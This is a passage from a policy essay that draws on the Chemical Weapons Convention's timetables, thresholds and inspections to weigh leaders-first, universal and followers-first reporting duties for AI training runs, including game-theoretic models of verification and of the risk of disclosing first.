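According to the convention, this order takes into account members' interest in "undiminished security during the destruction period". The difference between two members' stocks shrinks at each deadline, under what the convention calls levelling out. The slow start also helps maintain security, because each possessor had three years to see inspectors check the other's declaration before it had to destroy more than 1% of its own stock. By contrast, the Soviet plan of 1946 would have required the United States to destroy all its atomic bombs before any inspection.

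However, a state with chemical weapons may not delay its own work because another has fallen behind. It can lawfully escape its duties only by leaving the convention, which requires 90 days' notice and extraordinary events that have endangered its supreme interests.

Russia did fall behind, destroying its first 1% only in 2003, when the United States had already destroyed more than 20%. The United States carried on anyway. It had been destroying old chemical weapons under its own law since 1990, and both countries still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The timetable therefore worked for weapons that neither country valued very highly, so it is weak evidence that a similar one would persuade a leading AI developer to give up large training runs.

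### Thresholds in tonnes

Many chemicals that can be made into weapons also have peaceful uses. The convention sorts the riskiest into three lists, called schedules, and sets thresholds for the plants that handle them. These thresholds are the closest precedent for a compute threshold.

| Group | Example | Declaration required above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin | 100 grams a year for medical or research laboratories; any amount at a facility for protective work | Same |
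| Schedule 2: ingredients for weapons, made in modest commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3: made in large commercial quantities | Phosgene | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals made by synthesis | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 for some that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes a year |

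Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of mustard gas, but dyers also use it on cloth, according to StrategyPage's *NBC Weapons* (1999). Suppose a plant used 12 tonnes of it in 2024 and 4 tonnes in each later year. Its government must declare the plant's address, its capacity, the tonnage and the purpose. The government sends a forecast at least 60 days before each year begins and the actual figures within 90 days after the year ends.

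The 12 tonnes also make the plant liable to inspection. Because the rule covers the previous three calendar years, the plant remains liable through 2027, even though it now uses only 4 tonnes. This stops a company from avoiding inspectors by cutting back for a year. From 2028 the plant must still be declared but no longer faces routine inspections.

Inspectors must give at least 48 hours' notice and can normally stay for up to 96 hours. They compare the company's records with the declaration and take samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals. A plant that made 12 tonnes of phosgene instead would not have to declare it.

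Governments could copy several of these features for AI. They could require a declaration above a low compute threshold and an inspection above a higher one. Companies could also report less precise numbers. Declarations for Schedule 3 chemicals give only a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes, so competitors learn less from them.

Fixed tonnages suit chemicals better than fixed FLOP counts suit AI. A tonne of thiodiglycol makes the same amount of mustard gas today as it did in 1997, whereas compute thresholds would need frequent changes as training methods improve. Under the convention's quick procedure for technical changes to its annexes, a recommendation from the OPCW's Executive Council passes unless a member objects within 90 days. Even so, members didn't add Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 until 2020, two years after one was used in an attack in Britain.

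The convention also phased in inspections by how dangerous the chemicals were instead of by country. Inspectors were to visit every Schedule 2 plant above the inspection threshold within three years if possible, while visits to plants making unscheduled chemicals began only in the fourth year. In the Arms Control Association's *The CWC at the Two-Year Mark*, John Gee of the OPCW said inspectors had already visited just over 100 of about 120 declared Schedule 2 facilities.

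Countries with larger chemical industries do not always get proportionately more inspections. For Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals together, a country can receive at most three inspections a year plus one for every 20 declared sites, up to a total of 20. A country with 100 sites can therefore have 8% of them inspected each year, but one with 1,000 sites can have only 2% inspected. The cap limits the burden on major chemical producers, but it also lowers the chance that inspectors will detect a violation there.

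### Protecting secrets during an inspection

Companies feared that inspectors would help industrial spies. Before the convention took effect, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, concluded that a trade-off between verification and protecting trade secrets was unavoidable, but that companies could reduce the risk by preparing for inspections.

The convention protects confidential information through managed access, which lets the inspected side limit what inspectors see. It can cover equipment, log off computers, put away papers and let inspectors choose a sample of buildings instead of visiting them all. It can also restrict chemical analysis to checking whether a listed chemical or one of its breakdown products is present, so that inspectors don't learn the recipe for a commercial product.

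An inspected state that hides something must make every reasonable effort to show that what it hid is not part of a violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. An AI company could also cover its network equipment while inspectors counted chips, but it would be harder to show from a doorway what the chips were computing.

### Challenge inspections

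Routine inspections check what a country has declared. To look for something undeclared, any member can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members, or 31, vote to do so within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in the decision. Under MIRI's draft AI agreement, by contrast, the United States or China could block an inspection of itself.

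The accused country may receive only 12 hours' notice before the team lands, but it can then take up to 108 hours to let the inspectors in, which gives it about five days to clean up. To make that harder, the country must start recording vehicles leaving the site within 12 hours of the team's arrival. Once inspectors reach the perimeter, they can sample the air and soil and check outgoing vehicles, but they can't search people or private cars leaving the site.

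No member had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, and none appears to have done so since. The OPCW has only practised them, including in a trial in the United States that it reported completing in August 2001. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the convention's early years but never requested a challenge inspection. In April 2018, it joined Britain and France in bombing Syria, a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested an inspection instead.

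The power to search for undeclared weapons has never been tested in a real dispute, so it is a much less proven model for AI than routine inspections. Governments may have avoided using it because they worry that inspectors who found nothing would seem to clear the accused, or that the accused would demand an inspection in return.

### Late ratification and American exceptions

The convention was to take effect 180 days after the 65th country ratified it, even if the United States and Russia had not. By late 1996, 65 countries had ratified without either of them, so both faced a deadline. Countries that stayed out would have no vote in setting up the inspectorate, and from April 2000 members would be barred from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with them. The United States ratified on 25 April 1997, four days before the convention took effect, and Russia followed in November.

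American weapons sites opened to inspectors much sooner than American companies did. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes inspectors continuously monitoring destruction plants in Utah and on Johnston Atoll while Congress had still not passed the law needed to inspect private industry, even though the chemical industry supported ratification.

Congress passed that law in October 1998, and the Commerce Department issued its rules in December 1999. The United States submitted its main industry declarations in spring 2000, almost three years late. Other governments also had to turn a national duty into a duty on companies. Britain's authority still contacts about 350 organisations a year to collect its figures, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

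The American law also includes exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) explains that the law allows the president to block a challenge inspection and bars inspectors from sending chemical samples abroad for analysis. These exceptions protect military and commercial secrets. But a president who blocked an inspection would be refusing access that the convention guarantees, and other countries could cite the American example to justify doing the same.

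The Commerce Department also limited routine visits. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* reports that the department planned to host only one OPCW team at a time and to leave at least a week between industrial inspections.

### Late destruction

Neither Russia nor the United States finished destroying its chemical weapons by April 2007. Members extended their deadlines to April 2012, the latest date the convention allows, and both countries missed that too. By then the United States had destroyed about 90% of its stockpile and Russia about 60%. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline.

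Countries with small stockpiles were sometimes late too. Albania missed its 2007 deadline after its incinerator reportedly burned out. China complains that Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying weapons its army left in China during the Second World War, and may miss the next one in 2027 (Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026)).

### Did the delays make others less willing?

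Because the American industry declarations were late, the OPCW had to move some of the inspections it had scheduled at American plants for 1999 to other countries, whose governments resented the extra visits. European governments complained that their countries had received nearly 60% of industrial inspections in 1998, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

The Arms Control Association wrote at the time that the American delay had also reportedly led several countries to resist pressure to ratify faster. José Bustani, then head of the OPCW, told it that "everybody expects the United States to set the example". This is the clearest evidence in the convention's history that a leader's delay made others hesitate, but the report didn't name the countries, and they may have had other reasons.

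The effect doesn't seem to have lasted. The convention had 126 members in November 1999 and 193 in November 2026, and no country has left. The two largest possessors failed to destroy their weapons on time, but this apparently did little to slow the growth in membership. In 2011, members told the late possessors to finish as soon as possible and report more often, and only Iran voted against this.

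One likely reason is that inspectors were at the storage sites and destruction plants throughout, so other governments could see that the weapons were still under watch even though their destruction was late. They had no such assurance about American chemical plants before 2000, and their own companies were receiving the extra inspections. Other governments might similarly be more patient with a leading AI state's slow compliance if it had already let inspectors in.

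### Hidden stocks and small amounts

Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, by one count. It declared 26 sites, but a UN official told the Security Council in January 2026 that information given to the OPCW suggests more than 100 others may have been involved (United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*). In 2020, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* calls this the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons.

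Inspectors made much faster progress after President Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024. With the new government's help, they found a large undeclared stock in May 2026, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. In August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first in Syria since 2014. The new government has given them documents and access to witnesses and to sites they couldn't enter before. Under Assad, inspectors couldn't get a complete declaration even with the convention's legal powers.

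Russia's case is different because the OPCW verified the destruction of its entire declared stock. Britain still accuses Russia of using Novichok in England in 2018 and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, and says Russia probably killed Navalny with another toxin in 2024 (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*). Britain also says Russian forces use riot-control agents as weapons in Ukraine. Russia denies breaking the convention.

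Thresholds in tonnes offer little protection against poisonings, because a tiny amount of nerve agent can kill and a small laboratory can make it. A compute threshold would have the same weakness if small training runs could produce dangerous models.

Four countries remain outside the convention. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. SIPRI's *Chemical and biological weapon* linked Israel's reluctance to the collapse of weapons inspections in Iraq in 1998 and to fear of Iran, a member of the convention. Egypt's main stated reason for staying out has long been Israel's nuclear weapons, and that reason would have remained even if every possessor of chemical weapons had destroyed them on time.

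## Arguments for universal, leaders-first and followers-first duties

The Chemical Weapons Convention gave every member the same duties, California began with the developers that had the most revenue, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty sent inspectors mainly to states without nuclear weapons. A reporting duty for AI training could follow any of these approaches. Each has a serious argument for it, but each argument depends on a premise that may not hold for AI.

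### Leaders first

The argument for starting with the leading developers has four premises:

- The most dangerous capabilities appear at the frontier first.
- Leading developers can afford to comply.
- Others will accept a rule more readily once the leaders obey it.
- The leaders can carry the duty alone for a while without losing their lead.

Danger seems to appear at the frontier first, at least in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that in April 2026 two closed models produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever observed. The leaders also have far more money. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. The claim about acceptance has some support in arms control, where Brazil and China both want the states with the most weapons to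 act first. But neither has promised to accept more inspection if those states do.

The premise about keeping the lead is the most doubtful. David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, has said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month counts. A follower might overtake a leader that the rule slowed down, or copy whatever the leader disclosed.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* replies that Chinese developers gain a lot by staying just behind the Americans. They can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), adopt methods that others have already paid to test, and buy training data for less a few months later. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months.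 It thinks Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through distillation. If American developers held back each new model for another six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait another six months to copy it, so the gap might hardly change.

The same figures suggest that a leader could give up some compute without losing its whole lead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, and if all four are worth the same amount of time, each is worth about three months. A leader that gave up half its compute would then lose about three months of its lead.

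These estimates are rough, because there is little evidence about how much distillation helps. They also apply to a follower that depends on the leader, and a long slowdown would give that follower time to develop its own methods. But the reply is stronger for reporting than for the slowdown ChinaTalk discussed, because filing a report barely slows training. Reports also reveal less than products do. ChinaTalk mentions a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba that collected 151 million exchanges, mainly on software engineering and long tasks. A confidential figure for chips and training time would have been much less useful to Alibaba.

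There is also a political difficulty, because a government that waits until it feels safely ahead before slowing down may never do so. Dario Amodei wrote in September that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

### How long the leaders could go alone

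A leaders-first rule gives a government some warning before other developers catch up. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed systems before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. The length of the warning depends on how far the followers lag behind.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated, using an index that combines many tests, that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags for particular skills, with about seven months in September on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months in October for cyber capabilities. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI put the cyber lag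 at four to seven months, down from six to ten.

These figures compare open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States, because although most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, some American ones do too. For Chinese models, 80,000 Hours gives a lag of six and a half months, and ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI average of about seven. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could increase the lag to as much as nine months.

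Chinese state media give a different impression. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. But this is a difference in scores, which doesn't show whether closing the gap would take a week or a year.

The true lag may be longer than most of these estimates. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch AI's estimate from four months to nearly eight. Estimates based on release dates also leave out the time American developers spend using their best models internally. ChinaTalk adds about two months for this.

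Even seven months is short for a regulator. Under the quarterly schedule that BIS proposed in 2024, a company that finished a model just after one report might not have reported its test results for three months, and would then have had 30 days to answer questions. Together, these delays would use up all of a four-month lag and more than half of a seven-month one. Immediate reports of dangerous test results would save most of this time.

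Another problem with a compute threshold is that a follower can catch up in capability long before it has to report. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scores 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Kimi K2.5 only 5.8 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold of 10^25. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, but it would have to be more than six times too high for GPT-5 to fall below the threshold as well.

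Suppose a follower's largest run uses a sixteenth of the leader's compute, and the compute it uses grows fivefold a year. The follower will cross a fixed compute threshold about 21 months after the leader. If it matches the leader's capability after seven months, it will have a comparable model for about 14 months before it has to report one.

On current estimates, a leaders-first period that ended when followers caught up would last four to nine months, less than the year the European Union allowed between the start of its duties and the start of enforcement. A legislature would probably not pass a second law in that time, so if it intended to bind followers later, it would have to put their starting date or a capability test in the original law. California's SB 53 includes neither a starting date for followers nor a capability test.

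Delay is more harmful with open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that the White House's voluntary reviews check certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly don't cover open-source ones. If that is right, the government has chosen a leaders-first arrangement with no plan for the models that follow.

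### One duty for everyone

The case for a universal duty rests on different premises:

- A dangerous training run is equally dangerous whoever carries it out.
- If the same rule applies everywhere, a developer can't escape it by moving abroad.
- No party has to accept a lower status than another.
- All parties can be ready on the same date.

Moving abroad is a bigger concern for AI than for chemicals, because an AI company can rent chips in another country within days, while a chemical company would have to build a factory there. Even so, the rule would need only the countries with large clusters to take part, and some way to notice when another country started to build one.

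Equal status also has practical value, as Argentina and Brazil showed when they opened their nuclear plants to each other. A government can defend such an arrangement at home more easily than one that singles out its country for suspicion.

It is much less plausible that everyone could be ready at the same time. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and dozens of strong developers in China, so the Chinese government would have to bring many more companies into the system, some of them small. Qian notes that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. BIS estimates that reporting would take each company 333 hours a year, or about eight weeks of one person's work. That would be negligible for Anthropic but would take nearly 2% of a ten-person startup's working time.

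The slowest party can also hold up everyone else. If ten countries each have a 90% chance of being ready by a certain date, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all ten will be ready is 35%. For 20 countries it is 12%.

Supporters of a universal duty can answer that it need not burden everyone equally. A compute threshold would exempt small developers, and larger ones could file a one-page notice unless they were close to the frontier. The rule could also take effect before every country was ready. These are good answers, but they bring back some of the staggering that a universal duty was supposed to avoid. The rule would still include a promise, in the same text and from the beginning, that everyone who reaches a certain size will have the same duties. Followers may care about that promise even if only the leaders have anything to report in the first year.

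### Followers first

The argument for starting with the followers is mainly about preventing spread:

- The more parties have a dangerous capability, the more likely it is that one of them will misuse it or lose control of it.
- A party that does not yet have the capability gives up less by accepting limits.
- Leaders can offer followers something they need, such as advanced chips.
- Followers will accept an unequal arrangement for long enough to make it worthwhile.

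Nearly every country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the obvious precedent, but most members without nuclear weapons would have needed years to build one, and many did not want to. AI followers are months behind the leaders and are trying to catch up. China has dozens of capable developers, so the period in which only a few parties could build advanced AI systems may already be over.

Followers also have reason to fear that an unequal arrangement will become permanent. Brazil still objects to the hierarchy in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and India never accepted it. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why his country's developers should report smaller training runs to the Americans while OpenAI reported nothing to Beijing.

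The best reply is that the inequality could be temporary and followers could get something in return. Leaders might supply chips as soon as followers declared their clusters, and commit to start reporting on a fixed date. The Non-Proliferation Treaty set no comparable deadline for the nuclear-armed states. This deal would help only while followers still needed foreign chips and trusted Washington to keep its promise.

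There is also no good answer to the objection that, if leaders are exempt, nobody has to report the systems most likely to be dangerous. Capabilities can also spread from leaders through theft or distillation, and followers' declarations would reveal this only after it had happened. Followers-first reporting makes sense for tracking where chips go, but it is a poor way to find out what the most advanced models can do.

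### When inspection is unsafe in any order

All three orders assume that a party can allow checks without endangering itself. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why this is often false. A state may be unable to safely give inspectors enough access to expose cheating, because inspectors who enter a military base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

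Coe and Vaynman model two states, one that might secretly arm and one that wants to stop it. The first state will keep an agreement if it expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

- λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period.
- τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the value that the agreement creates, which sets the limit on how much a cheat can lose.
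- G is the gain from becoming armed, compared with being caught.
- k is the cost of the attempt.
- δ is a number just below 1 that makes future gains and losses count slightly less than present ones.

The left side is the expected loss and the right side is the expected gain. More inspection raises τ, so making cheating unattractive takes a minimum level of openness, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Their security requirement sets a maximum, above which the inspecting state has learned so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement.

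An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. For example, suppose inspectors need a 70% chance of detecting a secret attempt. If access becomes dangerous only when it gives them a 90% chance, the two states have room to bargain. If it becomes dangerous at 50%, they can't agree on inspections, whoever goes first. Coe and Vaynman reach similar results in an appendix where both states can arm.

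In the model, the two states could always reach an agreement if inspection revealed nothing except cheating, however tempting it was to cheat. With nearly perfect monitoring, neither would be worse off than without an agreement, and both would save the cost of an arms race. Agreement can therefore fail only when inspectors might also see something that endangers the inspected state. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s although it had ended its weapons programmes by 1996. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein believed that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow him. Because he obstructed them, inspectors could never convince Washington that the weapons were gone.

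The model assumes that everyone knows at once when secret arming has succeeded, which fits AI badly. A developer that had secretly trained a powerful AI system could keep using it in private, so inspectors might have to catch the training run while it was happening, which would require more openness.

However, a reporting duty needs less openness than a ban. Coe and Vaynman point out that monitoring can be looser when an agreement allows a state a hundred nuclear weapons than when it allows none, because a few hidden weapons matter less. Similarly, one missed training run would do less damage to an agreement that only required reports than to MIRI's proposed halt.

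The civilian uses of a technology affect both requirements. Inspectors need more access if military and civilian activities look alike, and they learn more secrets if the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Nuclear material is hard to monitor from outside because the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. But states have been able to accept inspection of these plants because inspectors there learn little about tanks, aircraft or most of industry. Warships are found in many more places but look different from merchant ships, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could rely on ordinary intelligence.

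Satellites eventually had both problems, and three rounds of American–Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. The Soviets wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans feared that inspections would expose sensitive military and commercial systems.

AI looks more like satellites than nuclear power because its military and civilian uses are hard to separate. The same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or analyse military intelligence, and a large data centre may do all of these. A reporting duty avoids part of this difficulty because inspectors only have to establish how much training took place. That is still hard to do without seeing other things, but it is a much narrower question than whether a model is a weapon.

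The first step should therefore need little access. Governments can already see many of the largest clusters by satellite, so confirming their size would reveal less than opening a training run to foreign inspectors.

### An illustration of the risk of going first

Even when a safe level of inspection exists, the party that goes first may get nothing in return. The following numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

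Suppose that full disclosure by both sides is worth 10 to the state that goes first, compared with no agreement. If it discloses everything and the other side cheats, it loses 16. Let *p* be the chance that the other side reciprocates. On average, going first pays if:

10*p* − 16(1 − *p*) > 0

This requires *p* to exceed 16 ÷ 26, or about 62%. In general, *p* must exceed the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible loss and the possible gain.

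The state could instead begin with a small disclosure, losing only 4 if the other side does not respond. Going first is then worthwhile if the chance that the rival matches this step is above 4 ÷ 14, or about 29%, assuming for now that a rival who matches it will complete the whole exchange. A government could therefore rationally try it even if it thought its rival was more likely to cheat than to cooperate.

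Changing the gain or the loss also helps:

| Arrangement | Gain if the other side reciprocates | Loss if it does not | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose everything first | 10 | 16 | 62% |
| Disclose everything, but with half the exposure | 10 | 8 | 44% |
| Disclose everything, with twice the reward | 20 | 16 | 44% |
| Half the exposure and twice the reward | 20 | 8 | 29% |
| Small first step that reliably predicts later conduct | 10 | 4 | 29% |

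Confidential computing might reduce the exposure, and chip licences might increase the reward.

The small first step works so well only on the assumption that the rival's response to it predicts what the rival will do later. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the rival is sincere, a 40% chance that it will cooperate early but stop before the step that would hurt it, and a 20% chance that it will refuse immediately. The first step then has an 80% chance of success, far above 29%. But half of the rivals who match it are insincere, so the chance of full reciprocity after a successful first step is only 50%, below the 62% needed to justify disclosing the rest. A state that went ahead anyway would lose 3 on average, because half of 10 minus half of 16 is −3.

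A party learns very little about its rival's sincerity from a first step that an insincere rival could easily match. The Soviet Union faced this danger under the American plan of 1946, and a leader would face it under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

Dividing the damaging disclosure into four equal parts limits the first state's loss to 4 at any one step, provided it stops as soon as the other side does. But the first state still needs a 62% chance of reciprocity to justify the last step, because the remaining gain is then only 2.5. Some disclosures, such as the location of a secret data centre, can't be divided.

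The calculation also assumes that neither side loses anything by having no agreement. If each side loses 2 without one, because both are racing dangerously, the chance needed for full disclosure falls from 62% to 54%. This is partly why people who fear advanced AI more are more willing to go first.

### Ways to avoid going first alone

Negotiators can often avoid making either side rely on the other's goodwill. The most direct way is a simultaneous exchange, like that of missile data under the INF Treaty. Two AI powers could exchange hashes of their declarations before revealing the declarations themselves, so that neither could change its figures after seeing the other's. The exchange would still be unequal if one side's information were more sensitive, and it would not show that either declaration was true.

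A treaty can also be written to take effect only after certain states ratify it. If a reporting agreement required ratification by both the United States and China, either could ratify it without fear of being the only one inspected. But either could also block the agreement by not ratifying it. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states and has never taken effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not require ratification by any particular state, so the two countries with the largest chemical weapons stockpiles could not hold it up.

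For AI, the condition could be a share of the world's computing capacity. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, could take effect only once it had at least 11 members that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. An AI agreement with a computing threshold could start with a few countries that have most of the chips, but not with a hundred that have almost none.

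Matched commitments work without a treaty. A company promises to admit an outside evaluator, or to publish its compute figures, as soon as named competitors do the same. This is safer than a unilateral promise, but if every company makes only conditional promises, they may all wait for one another. OpenAI made its pledge on embedded evaluators quickly because Anthropic had already made an unconditional one. The parties also have to define what counts as a match. For example, a government that publishes one annual total would not match one that reports every run.

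Deadlines help with rivals who cooperate early and stop later. A party can still stop reporting, but this becomes clear on the day it misses a deadline. The agreement could then automatically suspend the other side's next disclosure. Penalties could also discourage stopping, although heavy ones may frighten away honest parties who fear a false accusation. Better detection is safer because it deters cheats without adding to this fear.

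Grace periods let less capable parties join before they are ready to comply fully. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries could delay their cuts by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year. Rich countries had to stop using most CFCs, one group of these chemicals, by 1996, and developing countries by 2010. The followers therefore knew when they would have to comply, and the limit per person stopped them from using the delay to replace the leaders' consumption with their own. A fund financed by the rich countries helped pay for the change.

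A ten-year grace period would be far too long for AI, where followers catch up in months. A grace period could instead cover slower work, such as building a chip register or preparing for audits, while notice of very large runs would be due from the start. It could also end early for any developer whose model matched the capability leaders had when the agreement began.
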